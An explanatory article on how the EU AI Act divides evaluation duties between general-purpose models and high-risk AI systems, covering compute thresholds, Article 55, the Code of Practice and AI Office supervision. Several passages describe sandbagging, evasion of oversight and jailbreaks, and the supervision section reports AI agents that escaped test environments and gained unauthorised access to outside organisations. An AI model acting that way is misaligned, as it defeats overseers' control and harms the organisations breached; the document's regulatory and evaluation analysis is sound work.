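# How the EU AI Act divides evaluation duties between general-purpose models and AI systems

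## How the Act separates models from systems, and how to tell which duties apply

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm White & Case dates the change to 27 July in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Act binds companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

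The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and general-purpose AI models, the large trained components on which many of those products run. The rules for systems become stricter as the risk of the use increases. The Act bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses, imposes transparency duties on products such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against their intended purpose, while Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models for systemic risks. A company may have to do one of these evaluations, both or neither.

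The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the deadlines for the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

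### What the Act defines, and the term it leaves out

Article 3 contains the definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

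Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a serious danger from a model without such capabilities does not count. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

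Only recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes what turns a model into a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* begins with the aim of distinguishing models from systems for legal certainty. According to the recital, as quoted in the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, models are essential components of systems but are not systems on their own. They become systems when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. So a file of trained weights on a server is a model, and it becomes part of a system when a developer adds a chat window.

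Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as a kind of AI model, but Article 3 does not define "AI model" itself. This matters little for narrow models, because the Act places no separate evaluation duty on their developers until the models become part of a system. But it leaves unclear exactly what the Act regulates as a general-purpose model.

A sensible order for classifying a product follows from these definitions:

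1. Does the Act apply at all? Article 2 exempts models and systems that serve only scientific research, and systems for exclusively military, defence or national security use. It also exempts research, testing and development before market release, though testing in real-world conditions stays inside the law.
2. Is there a general-purpose AI model, and who is its provider?
3. Does that model pose systemic risk?
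4. Is there also an AI system, and is its use high-risk?

The fourth question needs an answer whatever the outcome of the second and third.

### The general-purpose test: 10^23 operations

Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion based on training compute and capabilities. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP), and it must be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to produce images or video from text. The compute threshold is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, which is recital 98's example of generality. A consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission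 raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples, built by academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent what the Act should cover.

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed actually achieved. For one image model in the Guidelines, 200,000 chip-hours at 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23. The architecture method, for large language models of the usual dense design, is

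C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens reaches 1.3 × 10^23 and lands above the line. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens reaches only 7.5 × 10^22 and lands below it, despite being six times larger.

The European Commission would not count a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, even though it meets the criterion. Conversely, a model that does not meet the criterion counts if, exceptionally, it shows real generality. The Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

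### The systemic-risk test: 10^25 operations

The next threshold is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The July 2026 amendment left that figure unchanged in the version reproduced by Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without new legislation.

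For the 10^25 threshold, the provider generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, whereas for the 10^23 threshold it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. If it generated 100 private synthetic samples and trained on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100 towards 10^25. It may leave out evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled this one. The last exclusion is generous, because distillation passes on the parent's capabilities for a fraction of the compute used to train the parent. Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could actually be above the threshold.

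Providers must make the estimate before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. In the same notification, they may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because its forecast benchmark scores are well below those of the most advanced models. That argument may become easier to make for models just above 10^25, since the Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the provider must still manage a risk that it has mitigated. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

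The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation. Unless the Commission designates the model, the provider does not have to notify the Commission or carry out the Article 55 evaluation.

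### The system, its use, and companies in both roles

If the model reaches users through an interface or inside a product, it is part of an AI system, which the Act classifies by its use. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed use in a sensitive area such as employment, or if it falls under the rules for regulated products, for example as a safety component. Training compute does not affect this classification, so a small statistical model that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a chatbot built on the world's largest model is not.

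The Act assigns provider status separately for the model and the system. If a laboratory supplies a model to a software company that builds it into a hiring tool, the laboratory is the model's provider and the software company is the system's. If the laboratory builds the tool itself, it holds both roles, and under recital 97 the model duties continue alongside the system duties. Article 3(68) likewise counts a vertically integrated company as a "downstream provider" of its own model. For such companies, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, also oversees the system.

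Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer then sells a system built on it in the EU. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use on the EU market. If it has, the customer becomes the provider of both the model and the system, and takes on an evaluation duty for a model it did not train.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

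Many companies fine-tune another company's model by training it further on their own data. A company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats everything descended from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the new version has a different name.

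For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is therefore 1 × 10^25. The number of parameters in the formula above is the same for both runs and cancels out, so a company that fine-tunes all the parameters crosses the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach it for now.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the fallback is one third of the relevant legal threshold.

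| Original model | Original compute | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | Known: 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model | Known: 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Other general-purpose model | Unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 |

Under this rule, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the first model in the table becomes a provider only if it does not know how much compute was used to train the original. Anyone planning a large modification should therefore ask the original developer for that figure or document an estimate.

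The modifier's duties also depend on the type of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the documentation duties cover only the modification. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification and evaluation, on the reasoning that the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change. A modification can also bring an ordinary model under the presumption of high-impact capabilities. For example, a modifier who adds 3.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 passes the one-third threshold. The Guidelines also count the compute used to train the original model, so the total of 1.25 × 10^25 triggers the presumption.

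### Where the model ends

All of this assumes that one can tell a change to the model from a change to the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) looked for a definition that would make that distinction clear. The study screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met its criteria, and included a manual review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from the work of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose 2019 framework borrowed from a standard AI textbook. In that framework, a model was a representation of the outside world that a system consults. By 2024 the OECD was also using "model" to mean the component that does the inferring.

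Their own proposal, for today's neural networks, is short. A model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Applied to the parts of a typical language-model product, it gives this result:

| Element | Part of the model? | Reason |
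|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Yes | Together they perform inference |
| Fine-tuning adapter (a small trained add-on to frozen weights) | Yes | Trained, and useless without the base model |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | No | An input, with no trained parameters |
| User's prompt | No | Data supplied at run time |
| Retrieval database | No | Data that the system looks up |
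| Temperature (randomness of the output) | No | A setting |
| Input and output filters | In some cases | Depends on whether they contain trained parameters |

The distinction between model and system is weakest for filters. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues class output filters and guardrails as system components without qualification. Their rule for adapters suggests how to classify a filter. Under that rule, trained parts belong to one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do so alone. A separately trained classifier that screens answers can work alone, so it looks more like a second model within the system. An evaluator needs to know whether a filter counts as part of the model, because testing with the filter on measures something different from testing with it off. Developers' labels are little help. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System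 Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the product level. Sun and colleagues endorse an earlier proposal that each provider state in its documentation where its model ends.

For most downstream companies, this definition and the compute criterion give the same result. A firm that writes a system prompt and connects a database has changed only the system and has spent no training compute. The two tests give different results for light fine-tuning, which alters the model itself and, as Sun and colleagues point out, can remove safety guardrails with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Guidelines leave the Commission room to treat that as a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the threshold more categorically,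 saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that removes safeguards from a leading model cannot safely rely on the FAQ's wording.

### Agents, in-house models and ESM3

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text. The European Commission says an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and forms a system because it usually has an interface, so the rules for models and for systems can both apply. The maker of a hiring agent built on another company's model is responsible for the system, and the model's provider is responsible for the model. A model's autonomy and access to tools can also help justify its designation under Annex XIII. The Commission calls these views preliminary. An agent's abilities depend heavily on the tools it can call, but Sun and colleagues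 leave open whether those tools are part of the system.

It is harder to tell whether the duties apply to models that never leave the company. The duties attach when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as a first supply for distribution or use in a commercial activity. The European Commission extends this to internal use where the model is essential to providing a product or service to others, or where it affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that runs its own large model to decide on loans would qualify on the second ground. A developer that uses an unreleased model only for its own research has a good argument that the duties do not apply, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. The answer is less clear for a developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products.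 The Guidelines leave it to case-by-case assessment whether that use is "essential", and a court might also ask how use without any supply to others fits the statutory wording.

ESM3, a family of protein-design models, shows a different kind of gap. The models handle proteins' sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and the smallest is free to download. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, including design and weaponisation. They based these ratings on the model's documentation, not experiments, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. The paper's legal point does not depend on the ratings. Only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, and the Commission's criterion for generality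 requires a model to generate human language, or images or video from text. ESM3 outputs proteins, so it does not meet the criterion and the analysis stops at the second question, even though Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output relevant to designation.

The open version may also fall below the Guidelines' compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 operations for it, but the Guidelines' formula, applied to its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens they report, gives about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an interface with safety filters. If so, their proposal to drop the language requirement from the Guidelines would cover the largest version but not the open one, which anyone can download. Because its criterion allows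 exceptions below the threshold, the Commission could still cover the open version by interpreting "generality" to include breadth within a single science, and then designating the model under Article 51. Qureshi and colleagues' more robust remedy, an amendment that allows designation without general-purpose status, would need new legislation.

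## Evaluating a general-purpose model with systemic risk

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
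- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, what result counts as a pass or how much risk is unacceptable. Most providers turn to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 for that detail. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into a procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, led the drafting of that chapter.

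### What following the Code proves

The Code is voluntary, but "most of the relevant providers" have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

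Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covers. The Code does not have this effect, although some commentary claims it does. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that has carried out every measure still has good evidence to put before the AI Office.

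### From a list of risks to a decision

Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how they assess and limit risk. They then complete the full procedure for each model at least once before placing it on the market. During development they also run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they chose in advance, for example when training compute reaches a certain level.

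The procedure begins with identifying risks. Signatories must always consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
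- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. To help them, the Code lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities (such as evading human oversight) and 10 propensities (such as a tendency to deceive).

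For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how harm could occur and gathers background evidence from literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It evaluates the model, works out the pathways from the model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a numerical range for probability and damage in euros, so two providers can both follow the Code and produce estimates that are not comparable.

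The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must add a safety margin in case tests understated the model's abilities, those abilities later improve, or safeguards fail. Suppose a provider sets a tier at breaking into a small company's network without human help, and its model completes all but the last step. With an adequate margin, the provider would treat the model as having reached that tier.

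If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the provider defines the risk tiers and judges its own model against them. The Code requires it to justify the tiers and the judgment, but sets no common limit for all providers.

The justification goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The report contains:

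- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation behind them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from external evaluators.

A reader can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model or just a refusal or a software fault. The provider must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed. The public has no right to the full report. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

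### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Appendix 3 contains the quality rules for evaluations in the full procedure, which Samwald and colleagues built around three scientific standards. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting: the sample is large enough, the test questions did not leak into the training data, and someone has read the transcripts. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, so evaluators should document how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

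The most demanding rules concern elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. A model may score badly because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little computing time or no tools. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both problems. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could manage and the context in which the signatories expect people to use the model.

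If a company plans to sell its model as a coding agent that can run commands and browse the web, the evaluators would need to test it with comparable tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act in several steps). Quizzing the model alone on hacking techniques would not be enough. If the risk scenario involves a skilled criminal group, the evaluators would also need to match the prompting and fine-tuning such a group could do.

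Evaluators must also test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning that removes those refusals. This testing must be more thorough the more the provider's decision depends on the safeguard. In its Model Report, the provider must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It cannot make that comparison if it tests only the finished chatbot with its filters on. The Code therefore gives evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse.

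The evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work can indicate. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a provider that gave its biosecurity team one week should be able to explain why.

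Signatories must also bring in external evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of them. There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has normally been through the full procedure already. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenario. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed that model itself.

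The other exception applies when the provider searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. The provider may then proceed without external evaluators, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How often providers can use this exception depends on what counts as "qualified". The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on that question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

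External testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on disclosure and user data, and they can normally delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days.

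### How the Code brings the system back in

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But a model's tools and setting affect what it can do, so several provisions require the provider to consider more than the trained weights.

| Provision | What the provider must consider | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | System architecture, other software and the computing power available when the model runs | What is reasonably foreseeable |
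| Appendix 3.2 | Tests that match the expected use, including scaffolding and tools | Integrations it plans or considers, and known integrations of similar models if it cannot exclude a similar use |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring of the model inside AI systems after release | Systems that the provider itself supplies or uses |
| Measure 7.6 | An updated Model Report after material changes in use or integration | Changes that materially undermine the case for accepting the risk |
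| Measure 10.1 | A description of how the model fits into AI systems | Integrations the provider is aware of |

The Code also uses the word "model" more broadly than Sun and colleagues do. Its glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and the Model Report must include the system prompt, which Sun and colleagues place outside the model. Evaluators working under the Code should therefore record the whole configuration they tested, not just the model's name.

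These rules almost require a provider to test its own products as systems. If a provider gives its chatbot access to email and a web browser, it must test the model with equivalent tools and monitor it inside the product. If it adds the browser after release, it may have to update the Model Report before the new version goes on sale, because access to additional tools can be a material change.

The rules are much weaker for other companies' products. A software firm might connect the model to payment systems through the provider's programming interface. If the provider does not know about the product and is not considering anything similar, Appendix 3.2 does not require a test that matches it. The provider might find out later through user feedback or by watching public software repositories, both of which the Code suggests. The provider must give downstream companies documentation, but the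 Code cannot oblige those companies to report back. Critics argue that the Act does not address systemic risk in such systems.

A provider that has not signed the Code has no obligation under it to take these measures. Article 55(1) still requires the provider to assess risks from the model's use, and it would struggle to do that credibly if it ignored the tools its customers give the model.

### What common benchmarks miss

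Standard benchmark scores are not enough to evaluate a general-purpose model with systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's risk taxonomy, using a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by what each one tests. More than half of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. None tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or develop AI autonomously, which are all central to loss of control.

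The study covered public question sets, whereas developers test for loss of control mainly with simulated tasks and red-teaming, so the zero does not mean that nobody tests for it. Still, a provider who submits a table of familiar benchmark scores has shown almost nothing about loss of control, one of the four risks it must assess. Question sets are also a poor way to find out whether a model will break out of a test environment, as models from two laboratories did in the summer of 2026.

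### Supervision since August 2026

The AI Office has four main powers over model providers. It can request documents and information under Article 91, and evaluate a model itself and demand the access it needs under Article 92. Article 93 allows it to require safeguards, or to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 allows fines, including for ignoring a request for information or blocking an evaluation. An implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, has governed the details since 10 August 2026. It covers the technical means of access, the selection of independent experts, and a provider's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings.

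The AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues", and the European Commission describes the formal powers as a fallback for cases where these are not enough. The Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia.

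Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the topics were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The questions arose because, during testing that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

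OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by November the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

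Any such case must address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before market release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises two positions on this exemption from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged escapes of this kind. A Commission official says the AI Office will not police testing as such, but considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

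Scannell's reading of the exemption is the more natural one if the exemption is read alone. In response, the Commission can cite Article 55(1), which expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Guidelines' rule on shared pre-training may also help the Commission, because it is harder to claim that the escaped version was not yet on the market if it came from the same run as a model already on sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is doubtful whether an accidental escape counts as a test.

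The Code is clearer on this point than the Act. Signatories promise to manage risk during development. The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats and lists sandboxes, or isolated test environments, as a safeguard. Signatories must also submit an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Commission can fine a provider only for violating the Act, so a broken promise under the Code matters mainly as evidence.

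The AI Office has few people to check what providers tell it. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the responsible unit's staff at 36. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in that unit in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed to support model testing and evaluation.

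That may be enough to read the Model Reports of a dozen or so companies closely. Repeating their evaluations would take much more work, since the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most single evaluations. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, starting with compute use and evaluation results.

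## Assessing a high-risk system in its context of use

An AI lab can complete every evaluation that Article 55 requires without finding out whether its model ranks job applicants fairly. If a hiring tool that uses the model is a high-risk AI system, the Act makes whoever builds the tool responsible for assessing this.

A software firm might sell employers a tool for ranking CVs that runs on a systemic-risk model made by another company (the laboratory). The firm accesses the model through an API and does not fine-tune it, but adds instructions, a scoring scheme and a screen that shows recruiters the ranking. The firm is therefore the system's provider, and each employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

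### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council narrowed this route in the amending law. Functions that only add convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, so its detailed requirements are in the law for that sector rather than in the Act.

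Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only those uses count, not everything in each area. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

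A provider can still take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

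The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database.

The CV-ranking tool cannot use the exemption, because ranking applicants is both an evaluation and a form of profiling. It remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Splitting the tool into modules would not exempt it either. A module that only converts CVs to a standard format could be exempt if it stood alone, but the Commission would assess the parser, scorer and sorter together if their joint output influences who gets an interview.

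Small differences in design can determine whether a system is high-risk. The draft exempts a program that uses a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications to write job descriptions. If the program works out the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

### When a general-purpose system counts as high-risk

Classification is harder for a product that can do almost any office task. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. If these materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough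 if the advertisements show the product sorting job applicants.

This reading is persuasive where the provider's marketing includes a high-risk use. It is weaker where the provider has said nothing about hiring, because the Act distinguishes intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, and a use can be foreseeable without being intended. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) addresses the status of multi-purpose systems as the first of four key questions about the draft.

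The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still listed the text as a draft in early September, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts.

### What the firm learns from the laboratory

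Before the firm can test its tool, it needs to know something about the model inside. Article 53(1)(b) requires the laboratory to give companies that integrate its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and licence;
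- the architecture, number of parameters, and formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed for integration;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the laboratory curated it.

This list does not include evaluation results. Annex XI puts the results of a systemic-risk evaluation in a separate file for the authorities. Even if the firm saw those results, it would learn about cyberattacks and weapons, but little about how the model processes the CV of a 55-year-old nurse.

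Article 25(4) can fill some of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and the European Parliament and Council made breaches punishable by fines. The firm could use the agreement to secure notice before the laboratory replaces the model, continued access to the version it tested, and any bias tests the laboratory has run. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act does not specify how developers who let anyone download their model should make these agreements with providers they may not know are using it.

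### Testing against limits set in advance

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before launch, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose. It must define these before testing, because otherwise it could choose thresholds to fit its results.

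For the CV tool, a sensible metric is the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool leaves off the shortlist. Suppose that before testing, the firm limits the overall miss rate to 12% and the gap in miss rates between groups to 5 percentage points. Because results vary from sample to sample, it also requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each measure to stay within the limit. Recruiters then rate past applications without seeing the tool's ranking, and judge 1,200 applicants to be qualified. All figures here are invented for illustration.

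| Applicant group | Qualified applicants | Missed by the tool | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 48 | 8.0% |
| Women | 600 | 54 | 9.0% |
| Under 50 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 50 and over | 200 | 32 | 16.0% |
| All | 1,200 | 102 | 8.5% |

For two groups with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the interval for the gap is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

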